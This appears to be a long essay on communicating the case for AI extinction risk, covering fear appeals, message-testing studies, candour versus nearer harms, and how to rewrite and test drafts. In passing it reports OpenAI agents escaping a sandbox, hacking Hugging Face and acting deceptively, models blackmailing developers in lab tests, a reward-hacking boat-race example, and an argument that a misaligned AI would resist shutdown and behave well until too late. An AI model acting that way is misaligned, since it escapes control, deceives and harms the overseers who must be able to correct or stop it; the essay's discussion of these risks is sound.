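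### Is alarm the right response?

If the danger is real, something seems to be missing in an actuary who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and feels nothing. We would think it strange if a parent felt no alarm on learning that their child had a 20% chance of dying, even if they did everything the doctors advised. Alarm can also be useful, since in Witte's model people don't consider a remedy until the threat has worried them.

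But an emotion can fit a situation and still be bad to have. If the danger lasts for 20 years, the facts might justify 20 years of alarm, and nobody could live or work well like that. Alarm also can't match the size of the risk, because how afraid people feel hardly depends on how likely the harm is.

Fear can also affect what people believe. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes a study by Nyhan and colleagues that used images of sick children to show the dangers of not vaccinating. The images increased belief in the false claim that vaccines cause autism, perhaps because people thinking about danger start to see it elsewhere. A frightened reader might similarly accept a weak step in the extinction argument, or support a law that does nothing to reduce the risk.

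Fear also doesn't lead people to any particular action. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* quotes the psychologists Schwarz and Clore as saying that fear doesn't predict whether someone will sell their shares, check the weather forecast or start running.

I think frightening readers is easier to justify when they have already weighed the argument and believe it than when they are still deciding. A reader can check whether fear is changing their judgment by writing down a probability for each of the six steps before looking at anything designed to frighten them. If the probabilities go up afterwards and the reader can't name a new reason, fear probably raised them.

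## Should a writer lead with extinction or with nearer harms?

A writer who doesn't want to frighten people could begin with nearer harms, such as those to jobs and children, rather than extinction. Some advocates recommend this even to people whose main worry is extinction. They expect more readers to care about the nearer harms, and hope that laws against them will also make a catastrophe less likely. Others think that anyone who believes AI could kill everyone should say so plainly.

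### The case for jobs and children

The fullest case for nearer harms is in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which staff at the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and Blue State published in November 2025. The paper gives psychological reasons why people resist the extinction argument, but it also stresses that AI is a low priority for the public. In several polls, about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. But the roughly 10,000 people Seismic surveyed in five countries in June 2025 ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Politicians risk little by ignoring a low-priority worry, especially when technology companies are lobbying against regulation.

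The paper also includes data on Google searches. Few people searched for "AI extinction", even after the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news outlets widely covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. The paper's caveat is that searches rise and fall with the news, so a spike doesn't show lasting interest.

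The researchers tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which themes might mobilise people. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. On average, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last.

### How the test worked

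The researchers used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, in which people repeatedly choose the best and worst items from a short list. Suppose a participant sees these four invented messages:

- AI could take your job.
- Chatbots are harming children.
- AI will make the rich even richer.
- AI could wipe out humanity.

The participant picks the message about jobs as the most compelling and the one about extinction as the least. Those two choices settle five of the six comparisons between pairs of messages. The job message beats the other three, and the messages about children and inequality both beat the one about extinction. We don't know whether the participant prefers the message about children or the one about inequality.

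Each participant in the real test answered 15 questions like this, each with four randomly chosen messages. Every message appeared about 3,500 times in all. A message that people picked as best and worst equally often would score about zero.

The advantage over ordinary ratings is that people can't call everything compelling, but they can't call everything unconvincing either. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the four messages and someone who would never sign a petition about AI both have to choose a best and a worst, and they could give identical answers. MaxDiff ranks messages against one another but doesn't measure what people believe or will do, so the lowest-ranked message might still persuade many people, or the highest-ranked might persuade nobody.

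This is a serious limitation for a paper about mobilising the public. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their jobs with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A worker who finds the job message the most compelling of the four might therefore sign up for a course but never write to a politician.

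Each theme had only three messages, so one bad one could also spoil its average. Mental health scored poorly largely because of the message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme would have averaged zero. Different sentences about extinction might have scored better or worse. A one-sentence message also can't contain six steps and the replies to them, so the test is better evidence about slogans and headlines than about essays.

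The paper's summary says that existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came last or second-last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Seismic's larger survey also suggests that different readers need different openings. It identified two groups as especially likely to take political action over AI. One worries mostly about its own jobs, while the other feels less threatened at work and worries more about future generations.

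The researchers are open about wanting to build public pressure for regulation, though that doesn't make their ranking wrong.

### Salience since the test

The fieldwork took place 11 months before the warnings of September 2026, and AI has become more important to voters since then. In early 2026, the American polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked it 29th out of 39 issues, although it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the firm's David Shor said that AI's importance had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year, and that it now ranked 22nd, about level with crime (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*).

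A middle place on such a list may be higher than it sounds. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion in Blue Rose's polling.

The rise is some evidence against the claim that warnings about extinction can't mobilise people, since Coxon's warning was about extinction. But the warning was also a story about a named person who gave up a job, and it came soon after an incident that made the danger look much less hypothetical.

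### The Hugging Face incident

Harvard Gazette's *Who's in charge here?* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents went rogue and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and tools. A test of political messages soon included the story.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial up when they respond well to what they hear and down when they don't, so researchers can track reactions to each sentence. Listeners may turn the dial up because they like how a sentence sounds, even if they don't believe it.

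The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Appeals to expert opinion also did badly in AI Impacts' poll.

For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox" (the closed environment meant to contain it during a test), then hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Both conservatives and liberals now found catastrophic risks plausible. Engagious had not expected to need a real case of harm to persuade them.

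The story may have worked because listeners could picture it and didn't have to trust an executive. But other parts of the script changed too. The second version acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the more popular claim that AI is dehumanising. Engagious, a firm that tests messages, reports neither the size of its groups nor their scores. Focus groups are generally small, so these results are better seen as promising ideas for a writer to try than as measurements of public opinion.

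Engagious recommends beginning with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describing Hugging Face, then catastrophe, and finally laws that could help. This order puts nearer harms first but still includes extinction. However, the firm didn't report testing a script that began with Hugging Face, so we can't tell whether the opening about jobs helped or just delayed the part that persuaded people.

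A horrified listener could also read too much into the incident. It is good evidence for the second step of the extinction argument, that developers can't yet reliably give their systems the goals they intend. It is much weaker evidence for the fifth step, that AI systems would defeat humanity. A writer who uses the story should explain which step it supports.

Some advocates of regulation also criticise stories about rogue agents. The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how Americans think about public issues, argues in The Contrarian's *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI* that describing AI systems as characters with motives leads people to think about keeping them out or punishing them, instead of about the companies that build them. It also warns that an apocalypse sounds inevitable, so people stop looking for solutions. It prefers to emphasise that AI is a product made by people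 whom lawmakers can regulate.

The warning about inevitability fits Witte's prediction about people who see no remedy. The worry about rogue agents fits less well with a Senate hearing that Zvi Mowshowitz describes. According to an observer he quotes, the senators talked at length about agents escaping control, and every one of them wanted new laws and much stricter liability for developers. One asked whether to make it illegal for AI systems to build their own successors. But the senators had studied the incident, and a casual reader might react differently.

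### The case for candour

Nate Soares thinks that many people who fear extinction talk about milder dangers because they wrongly assume the truth will be badly received. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence could start to wipe people out in as little as three years.

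Soares argues that if a speaker seems embarrassed to believe that AI could kill everyone, listeners will treat the belief as embarrassing. He also thinks people get suspicious when a proposal is too small for the danger meant to justify it. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. Soares had advised the people drafting it to be much more explicit about extinction. He thinks politicians saw the bill as ordinary regulation of a growing industry, because people who expected everyone to die would have asked for more than annual reports.

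A friend who helped write the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly milder version might have survived. Soares admits that the veto doesn't show which of them was right. In the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, someone objected that a stronger bill would have been easier to attack and that few opponents would have changed sides. Soares replied that he remembered expecting his version to be less likely to pass but better for the public debate.

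Soares's other evidence is the praise that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* received before publication. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. This surprised Soares, and it suggests that serious people can hear the argument without recoiling. But most of the elected officials and AI workers they asked declined to comment, and few of the celebrities they cold-emailed replied. Praise from individual readers also doesn't show that a blunt book persuades more people than a cautious one.

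A later and clearer case of persuasion is Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the book had already convinced him that the risk was real before the Hugging Face incident and Coxon's resignation. Casar is only one reader, but he chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and a campaign that needs to convince legislators may gain more from one of them than from thousands of petition signatures.

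MIRI takes the same approach. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) gives three reasons for being blunt. First, many other groups already water down their message, which leaves a gap for a candid one. Second, audiences are tired of politics as usual and can tell when someone is manipulating them. Third, MIRI wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development, and it doesn't think politicians will ever agree to one unless they understand that the alternative is everyone's death, including their own children's.

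The first reason gets weaker as more people follow the advice, and the gap to fill is smaller after September 2026. MIRI also doesn't seem to think every audience needs to hear from it directly. It planned to produce less new material in 2026 and do more to support others who were raising the alarm with their own audiences (MIRI, 2025).

A writer can also be candid without agreeing with MIRI, by stating their own p(doom), even if it is 5%. One commenter on Soares's post pointed out that a person who doesn't believe everyone will die can say just as firmly that the risk of extinction is real and that society should do more about it. Another put the danger at about 25% and couldn't honestly say "this should stop" without adding how, because some ways of stopping might make things worse.

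### Support for the wrong remedy

Readers won over by warnings about job losses may support remedies for job losses. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* reports that about three-quarters of more than 3,000 likely voters polled in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio supported a guaranteed jobs programme for Americans laid off because of AI. Such a programme could be an excellent policy, but it would do nothing to stop a company from building a system it couldn't control.

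*From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that measures prompted by nearer harms could later help with more dangerous systems, an effect it calls "spillover". For example, public anger about a chatbot's role in a suicide could lead to compulsory safety testing, independent audits, liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers. The paper compares this to the way air quality, biodiversity and energy security gradually became a single cause, "the environment". It also admits that lawmakers might stop at age limits or parental controls for chatbots, which could calm the public without reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

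Whether nearer harms are the better choice for a campaigner depends on how much action on them also reduces the risk of extinction. Suppose a message about jobs gets 100 readers in a thousand to write to a politician, and a message about extinction gets 40. The jobs message reduces the risk of extinction more only if a letter about jobs is more than 40% as effective at reducing that risk as a letter about extinction. Nobody has measured this percentage, and MaxDiff can't measure how many readers each message would get to write.

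Engagious's first round offers some support for the spillover strategy. Participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The recommended list includes government testing of AI systems, mandatory reporting of worrying incidents and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis. A campaigner who wants these may not need to convince anyone that extinction is likely.

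Nearer harms might build enough support for testing and audits, but the worldwide halt MIRI proposes would be very hard to justify without the risk of extinction. Banning the development of all frontier AI would be an extreme way to protect jobs or children, and a voter who cares only about those could reasonably prefer retraining or tighter rules for chatbots. So part of the disagreement between the two camps is about which policies to pursue.

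### Does talking about extinction distract from present harms?

People who care mainly about present harms fear that leading with extinction will draw attention away from problems such as biased algorithms, misinformation and lost jobs. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, between February and June 2024. They randomly assigned people to read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone wouldn't influence the results.

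As expected, the headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third experiment was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests.

The one hint of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk rated the likely impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed significance after the correction. When Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question with a larger sample, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, easily small enough to be chance.

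The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes the study as evidence that the distraction claim is simply untrue. That is roughly right for readers' opinions. But a participant could rate both kinds of harm 9 out of 10, whereas a newspaper has one front page and a parliament has limited time. The experiments didn't test whether years of warnings about extinction change what editors print or governments fund. MaxDiff has the opposite weakness, because it forces people to choose between worries they could easily have at the same time.

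Scholars have kept arguing since the results came out. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) still want attention to move from the worst possible consequences to how AI is built into society, partly because they think speculation about extinction harms efforts to regulate AI now. Gilardi says in the University of Zurich's account of the study that the debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". A writer can at least mention extinction without much fear that readers will stop caring about deepfakes.

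### Mobilising people or explaining an argument

Some of the disagreement about what to lead with is about evidence. Seismic's researchers think messages about extinction don't mobilise people, while Soares thinks they do if the speaker is candid. An experiment could compare messages about extinction with messages about nearer harms by counting letters and signatures instead of preferences, and by recording which laws people asked for.

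No experiment can settle what the writing is for. In *Communications in hard mode*, a writer at MIRI says the job has two parts, telling the truth as MIRI understands it and getting the world to respond. The two can conflict. If a reader works through all six steps of the argument, decides that the fourth is wrong and does nothing, a campaigner has failed but someone who only wanted to explain the argument has succeeded.

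The MaxDiff ranking matters much less to a writer who wants to explain the extinction argument than to a campaigner. An article about extinction can't switch to job losses because more people fear them. The ranking might still help the writer choose an opening, provided the opening is also part of the argument. The first step of the argument is that companies will pay for systems that pursue goals, and an office worker whose employer has given a month-long project to an AI agent has seen why. Hugging Face illustrates the second step. A deepfake of a politician is a real harm, but it mostly shows what people can do with AI, so an article that opened with one would still have to make the whole extinction argument.

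The writer should also mention extinction in the title or first paragraph. Someone who came to read about their job and finds human extinction halfway down the page may reasonably feel tricked, and then has less reason to trust the other five steps.

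## How can a writer make the reasoning accessible without distorting it?

Here is an invented paragraph by someone who has followed the debate over AI extinction for years and writes mainly for others who have:

> Given orthogonality and instrumental convergence, a sufficiently capable optimiser that isn't aligned will disempower humanity by default. RLHF only shapes outputs, so inner alignment is still unsolved, and we only get one shot. My p(doom) is 50%. Anyone who seriously engages with the arguments ends up in roughly the same place.

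The nurse, the philosophy teacher, the actuary and the shopkeeper would probably stop reading in four different places.

| Where | Who stops | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "orthogonality" | The nurse | An undefined term. It means that a system can be very intelligent and still have almost any goal. |
| "will disempower humanity by default" | The philosophy teacher | Skipped steps. The writer doesn't explain why the system would try to take power from everyone, or why it would succeed. |
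| "My p(doom) is 50%" | The actuary | An unexplained probability, with no calculation and no conditions. |
| "Anyone who seriously engages" | The shopkeeper | A tone of certainty. It implies that people who disagree haven't tried. |

The 50% estimate also fits badly with the rest of the paragraph. Somebody who thinks the chance is only 50% must doubt at least one step, but the writer sounds sure of every step and never says which ones are in doubt.

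Writing for insiders is fine if the writer is open about it. *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism, tells readers that they need a different introduction if they don't know what "orthogonality" or "instrumental convergence" is.

### A version for a newcomer

A writer could rewrite the paragraph in eight steps. Some have support from tests on texts about AI, some only from research on other subjects, and some rest on judgment.

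| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose the reader and the aim | Judgment |
| 2. State the claim and its uncertainty early | Tested elsewhere |
| 3. Replace each term of art with what it means | Tested elsewhere |
| 4. Write out every step of the argument | Judgment |
| 5. Attach a real example to an abstract step, and say what it doesn't show | Tested on AI texts (the example); judgment (the limit) |
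| 6. Raise the reader's objection and answer it at once | Tested elsewhere, with mixed results |
| 7. Separate what the writer argues from what the writer feels | Judgment |
| 8. Say what can be done | Tested elsewhere |

Suppose the writer chooses the nurse, and wants her to be able to explain the argument to a colleague and say which part she finds weakest. The result might look like this:

> Companies are trying to build AI that is better than people at almost everything. If they carry on as they are, I think there is about a 50% chance that everyone will die or that people will permanently lose control of their future, though many experts put the chance much lower and some put it higher. I get that figure by multiplying the chances of six steps, each estimated as if the earlier ones have happened. First, companies will build AI that can work towards a goal for weeks without help, because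 customers will pay a lot for it (95%). Second, some of these systems will end up with goals that nobody intended (80%), because developers can't write a goal into an AI. They reward it for good results in training, and it may learn a different goal that earned the same rewards. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents went rogue and hacked another company, which shows that developers can't yet rely on their systems to stay within limits, but not that an AI could defeat humanity. Third, such systems will become much better than people at science, strategy and persuasion (95%). Fourth, a system with the wrong goal will try to take control from us (85%), because it can't reach the goal if we switch it off. Most people have goals and don't hurt anyone to reach them, but they also care about other people, and I doubt that training will reliably make AI care enough. Fifth, it will succeed (85%),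 because it would expect us to try to switch it off and could behave well until it was too late. Sixth, we will then die or live on with no say in what happens (95%), and we won't get a second chance. If you think one of these steps is much less likely than I do, your total should be lower. I find this frightening, but my fear isn't a reason for you to believe it. Governments could make companies pass independent safety tests, or agree to stop building more powerful AI until somebody works out how to prevent unintended goals. I don't know whether either would be enough, but you could ask your member of parliament where they stand.

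This is about seven times as long as the original. Some readers will stop reading because of the extra length, but the original was short only because it left out most of the argument.

### The reasons for each change

Choosing the nurse as the reader determines how much to explain. The philosophy teacher would want several more pages on the second reason, but the nurse would probably not finish them.

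How much people know about AI may also affect how they react to a warning. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, gave 500 American adults either the usual one-line disclaimer or a set of cards about the risks of asking chatbots for health information. Among participants who knew more about AI, those who read the cards felt surer about when to use a chatbot than those who saw only the disclaimer. Participants who knew less lost more trust in chatbots but didn't become any surer about when to use them. These findings are tentative because the researchers measured knowledge with two questions and ran 15 comparisons of this kind.

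The 50% comes in the second sentence so that the nurse knows what the writer is claiming before she decides whether to read on. Writers often worry that admitting uncertainty will cause readers to trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* reports five studies in which expressing uncertainty in numbers did little harm to trust, while saying in words that a figure was uncertain did more. Other results are mixed. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes a study in which people trusted scientists less after reading a range for future COVID-19 deaths than after reading a single number.

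All of this concerns quantities that someone can eventually count. A p(doom) is one person's judgment, and readers may treat it differently. But if the writer has doubts, leaving them out would misstate the claim, regardless of the effect on trust.

The rewrite replaces technical terms instead of defining them, because research on jargon found that definitions didn't make a text feel easier to read. The replacements must still be accurate. Replacing "orthogonality" with "AI might turn evil" would be shorter and more exciting, but wrong. The rewrite reduces "instrumental convergence" to the point about switching the system off. This omits money and other resources, which the term also covers, but the fourth reason needs only one motive for taking control. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, becomes "they reward it for good results in training". The rewrite keeps the word "expect"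 when describing what a system might do, since humanlike wording seems to have little effect on readers' opinions.

Readers can object to a step in an argument only if the writer states it. AI Impacts sets out each of its ten arguments as a short list of premises. One argument says that humans dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, so an AI with better abilities would dominate humans. Because the premise is written down, readers can easily test it on other animals. As AI Impacts points out, elephants are much more intelligent than beetles, but it isn't clear that elephants have dominated beetles.

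Writing out the steps can change the writer's mind too. A writer who can't defend an average probability of about 89% per step should lower the overall estimate of 50% before publishing.

Explaining how a danger arises may not make it more convincing. Some participants in Zhou and colleagues' study read extra cards about how language models produce their answers. Their trust in chatbots was another 0.21 standard deviations lower, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and they were no surer about when to use a chatbot. Writers explain the steps of an argument so that readers can judge them.

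More specific warnings had a clearer effect. Cards about risks in health care lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than cards about the general risks of language models. This result and the reactions to the Hugging Face story in Engagious' focus groups support using a real example. Nobody has tested how adding a sentence about what the example doesn't show would change the effect. The sentence might weaken it, which would be appropriate if readers would otherwise conclude too much from the example.

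Research on teaching offers some support for answering objections openly. A refutation text states a common misconception, explains why it is wrong and then gives the correct explanation. *Changing Pre-Service Teachers' Beliefs About Self-Regulated Learning* says that refutation texts usually work better than ordinary explanations, but *Refuting misconceptions in medical physiology* found no such advantage among medical students. *An Attempt to Correct Erroneous Ideas Among Teacher Education Students* reports that refutation texts corrected teachers' mistaken ideas about education, but the effect disappeared within a month and the teachers still intended to use the same methods.

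Thorstad makes much the same objection to the fourth reason as the nurse does, and nobody has shown that he is wrong. So the rewrite answers with "I doubt" and gives the step a probability of 85%, rather than correcting the reader as a biology textbook would correct a misconception. The answer comes straight after the objection because objections without answers lowered people's estimates in AI Impacts' first poll.

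Linch (2026), who reviewed earlier introductions to AI risk before writing a new one, thinks many of them spend too long on disputes that only insiders care about. Linch is right that answering objections readers would never have thought of wastes their time, and the best way to learn which objections they do have is to ask people like them. Linch's ideal essay also answers objections so subtly that readers don't notice. That would be more pleasant to read, but readers can't judge an answer they haven't noticed.

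The original paragraph mixed feelings with reasons. "We only get one shot" is partly a claim about whether anyone could correct a mistake and partly an expression of alarm. The rewrite keeps the claim in the sixth reason and states the fear in a separate sentence. Health campaigns have generally worked better when they included a remedy, so the final sentences name some remedies and say that these might not be enough.

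### A version for someone who feels nothing

The actuary already accepts the argument and doesn't need a clearer explanation of it. If feelings depend on what people can picture, the writer could change the opening and leave everything from the first numbered reason onwards exactly as it was:

> The next paragraph asks you to imagine losing people you love. You can skip to the numbered list without missing any of the reasons.
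>
> Think of a child you know and work out the year she will turn thirty. Picture the party, who would come and who would be late. Companies are trying to build AI that is better than people at almost everything. If they carry on as they are, I think there is about a 50% chance that everyone will die or that people will permanently lose control of their future. If everyone dies before that year, there will be no party. Many experts put the chance much lower and some put it higher. The numbered list gives my reasons and how likely I think each one is if the ones before it are true.

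Both versions make the same claims about AI. "She will never turn thirty" would have more force, but it would replace a 50% chance with a certainty and add a date that the first version doesn't give. Describing a virus killing the guests would add a claim about how they die.

An opening like this is best kept for people who accept the argument, though no experiment has tested it on them. Comparing responses to the two versions can show whether the party changes what people believe. Both versions contain the same reasons, so people who read the second should give the same p(doom), on average, as people who read the first. If they give a higher one, the party raised it, even though it is not evidence about AI.

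### Would it work for a false claim?

The birthday party would be just as moving if the extinction argument were wrong. In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), Scott Alexander calls methods like this symmetric weapons, because they work equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong. He says people who rely on them can at best "win by coincidence". A health agency can make a touching documentary about a smoker with lung cancer, but a tobacco company can make one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. If both hire good film-makers, audiences will find both convincing.

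Alexander thinks logical debate is asymmetric. In ideal conditions, people who are right can bring stronger evidence, so debate helps them more.

A writer can test a method by trying it on a claim known to be false. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, started up in 2008, some people feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. An essay defending that claim could still open with a scene at a party, but a numbered list of reasons would fail, because one of them would have to be that collisions this powerful are dangerous, and cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth with more energy than that for billions of years. A writer who raised this objection and tried to answer it honestly would have to abandon the essay.

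Laying out each step of the argument, admitting the limits of examples and answering objections all help true claims more than false ones. Plain words help both equally, but true claims still need them. Methods that could persuade readers even if the writer gave no reasons deserve suspicion.

How much explicit reasons help also depends on whether the reader can check them. Alexander once found false arguments about ancient history as convincing as the true ones, because he couldn't check either. The nurse can judge whether companies will pay for AI that finishes long jobs, but probably not whether such a system could hide its intentions from the people who built it. When readers can't judge a step in the argument, a writer can help by linking to its best critic.

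*Asymmetric Weapons* (Ravid, 2021) repeats Davis Kingsley's warning that some methods favour the side that is wrong. Anecdotes could be one of them, because a liar can invent whatever story fits best, while an honest writer can use only true ones.

Alexander doesn't tell people to give up symmetric weapons, since their opponents will keep using them. But he objects to treating disagreement as if the writer already has the truth and only needs a more engaging way to deliver it. He prefers projects like the study that four researchers designed together after disagreeing about whether correcting people's false beliefs makes them cling to those beliefs more. It found that corrections generally don't backfire. He also suggests that two journalists who were arguing over gun statistics could have written one article together, including nothing that either rejected. Someone writing about AI extinction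 could do the same with a sceptic. They would need to agree that the draft states each step and objection fairly, even if they still disagreed about the conclusion.

### How existing introductions do it

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that answers common questions. In *Resources for Introduction*, they explain that it is not meant to be read from end to end. The If Anyone Builds It index gives a one-line answer to each question and says how long the full answer takes to read. For example, the short answer to whether ChatGPT could kill us all is no, because the worry is about future AI. The index also includes a question about Yudkowsky and Soares's conflicts of interest. This format works well for handling objections because a reader with one doubt can go straight to the answer.

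Some of the wording is less welcoming. *Resources for Chapter 5*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, answers a long list of reasons superintelligence might turn out well, but calls them "hopes and copes". A philosophy teacher with a serious objection to the second step may be put off by that label.

In the supplement, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* says that the book's title doesn't express complete certainty, and compares it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. People do talk this way in emergencies, but both friends know what poison does, whereas many readers of the title doubt that AI is deadly. Most people who see the title will also never see the explanation.

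The website AISafety.info says in *What is this site about?* that it aims to inform people about the risk of extinction without promoting any particular policy, and to represent all the major positions when researchers disagree. Its two introductions differ in how certain they sound. *Intro to AI safety* summarises the case in four claims, and the first three use "may" or "could". The longer *A case for AI safety* presents the same case as a narrative and gives the sceptics two sentences. Its summary says that experts disagree about whether people will lose control, but a later heading reads "AI Takeover Leads to Human Extinction", and the text compares humanity to a novice whose defeat by a chess grandmaster is inevitable.

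The narrative is probably more enjoyable to read, and it has good examples. In one, researchers trained an AI to get a high score in a boat-racing game, and it went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race. AISafety.info adds that examples like this aren't especially worrying in themselves, which is the kind of limit the fifth step of the procedure calls for. But qualifiers such as "may" slow a story down. Writers who turn a list of claims into a story should compare the two afterwards to check whether the claims have become stronger.

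Linch's *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* (2026) begins with four plain claims and then defends each one. Before the last, Linch asks readers whether any of the earlier points seem implausible. This is a simple way to help readers find their own objection, and few introductions do it. But Linch then says that most reasonable people will be quite concerned, which makes it harder for readers to say they doubt one of the points.

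The fourth claim, "this can all end very badly", covers the last three of the six steps, in which AI systems come into conflict with people, win, and leave humanity dead or powerless. Thorstad and Vermeer disagree with the extinction argument at these steps, so the shortest part of the summary hides much of the dispute. Linch also describes one example more strongly as the essay goes on, writing first that AI models blackmail developers "in some lab conditions" and later that nearly all the leading models are willing to try it "in many situations".

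Linch admits that the essay still has unnecessary details, some jargon and some arguments with imaginary critics. Other introductions have different strengths. *Deadly by Default* says that it is written for a smart high-schooler and that its 8,000 words will take 25 to 45 minutes to read. Its author also mentions working for MIRI. The 80,000 Hours page *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* accompanies a video about the book and lists several critiques of the book, including the one by Barnett and colleagues.

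### Testing a draft

Writers are poor judges of their own drafts. Alexander points out on his current blog, Astral Codex Ten, that advocates with a cautious message and advocates with a blunt one both say what they believe, and each group also thinks its own style is better publicity. At least one group must be wrong about any given audience.

A writer can run a first test with just a few strangers who resemble the intended reader. The writer should pay them whether or not they finish, ask them to stop reading wherever they normally would, and note where that is. The readers then explain the argument from memory in their own words, while the writer counts how many of the six steps they mention and records any claims they added, such as that the AI hates people. It also helps to ask what objections they had at each point. Asking whether the text was clear is much less useful, because polite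 readers will say yes even if it wasn't.

Five readers are enough to find the worst problems. If a phrase would stop one reader in three, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the five will stop there. But if it would stop only one in ten, there is about a 59% chance that none of them will.

Comparing two openings takes far more people. Suppose that 50% of readers finish the article with the old opening, and the writer hopes that 60% will finish it with the new one. Each visitor sees one of the two at random, with the same title and the same text afterwards. The number of readers needed for each version is roughly:

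(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 384

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, a one in 20 chance of seeing a difference when there is none. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, a four in five chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The middle bracket measures how much chance affects the two completion rates, and 0.1 is the difference between them. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so the writer needs about 390 readers per version, or 780 in all.

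These readers have to open the article, so if only 15% of those who see the title do, about 5,200 people have to see it. The number of readers needed also depends heavily on the size of the improvement. Distinguishing 50% from 70% takes about 93 readers per version, while distinguishing 50% from 55% takes nearly 1,600. A blogger with 200 readers should therefore stick to asking strangers to restate the argument.

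Readers can finish an article, or be alarmed by it, without understanding it. When Zhou and colleagues tested their risk cards, trust in chatbots fell by 0.45 standard deviations, but people became no more confident about deciding when to use one. If the study had measured only trust, the cards would have looked like a complete success.

A writer can measure understanding with a short quiz, as Hou and colleagues did, and ask about worry and p(doom) separately. The researchers excluded everyone who failed the quiz, but a writer should count those people because they didn't understand the text. Of the 200 people who read about language models in humanlike terms, 175 passed, compared with 162 of the 200 who read a version without those terms. A gap that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, and there was almost no gap for the texts on recommendation systems. Even so, the result is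 a reason to check that more careful wording hasn't made a draft harder to follow.

Asking readers beforehand how much they know about the subject also helps, since a draft that does well with newcomers may do badly with experts.

Suppose a writer compares two openings. After the first, 60% of readers can restate the argument, and readers' average worry is 4 out of 10. After the second, 45% can restate it, and the average worry is 7. A writer whose aim is to explain the argument should keep the first.

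The test could also include a question about how likely people think each step is. If the reasons are persuading people, those who doubt a step should end up with a lower p(doom) than those who accept every step. If everyone's p(doom) rises by the same amount whichever steps they doubt, something other than the reasons is probably persuading them.
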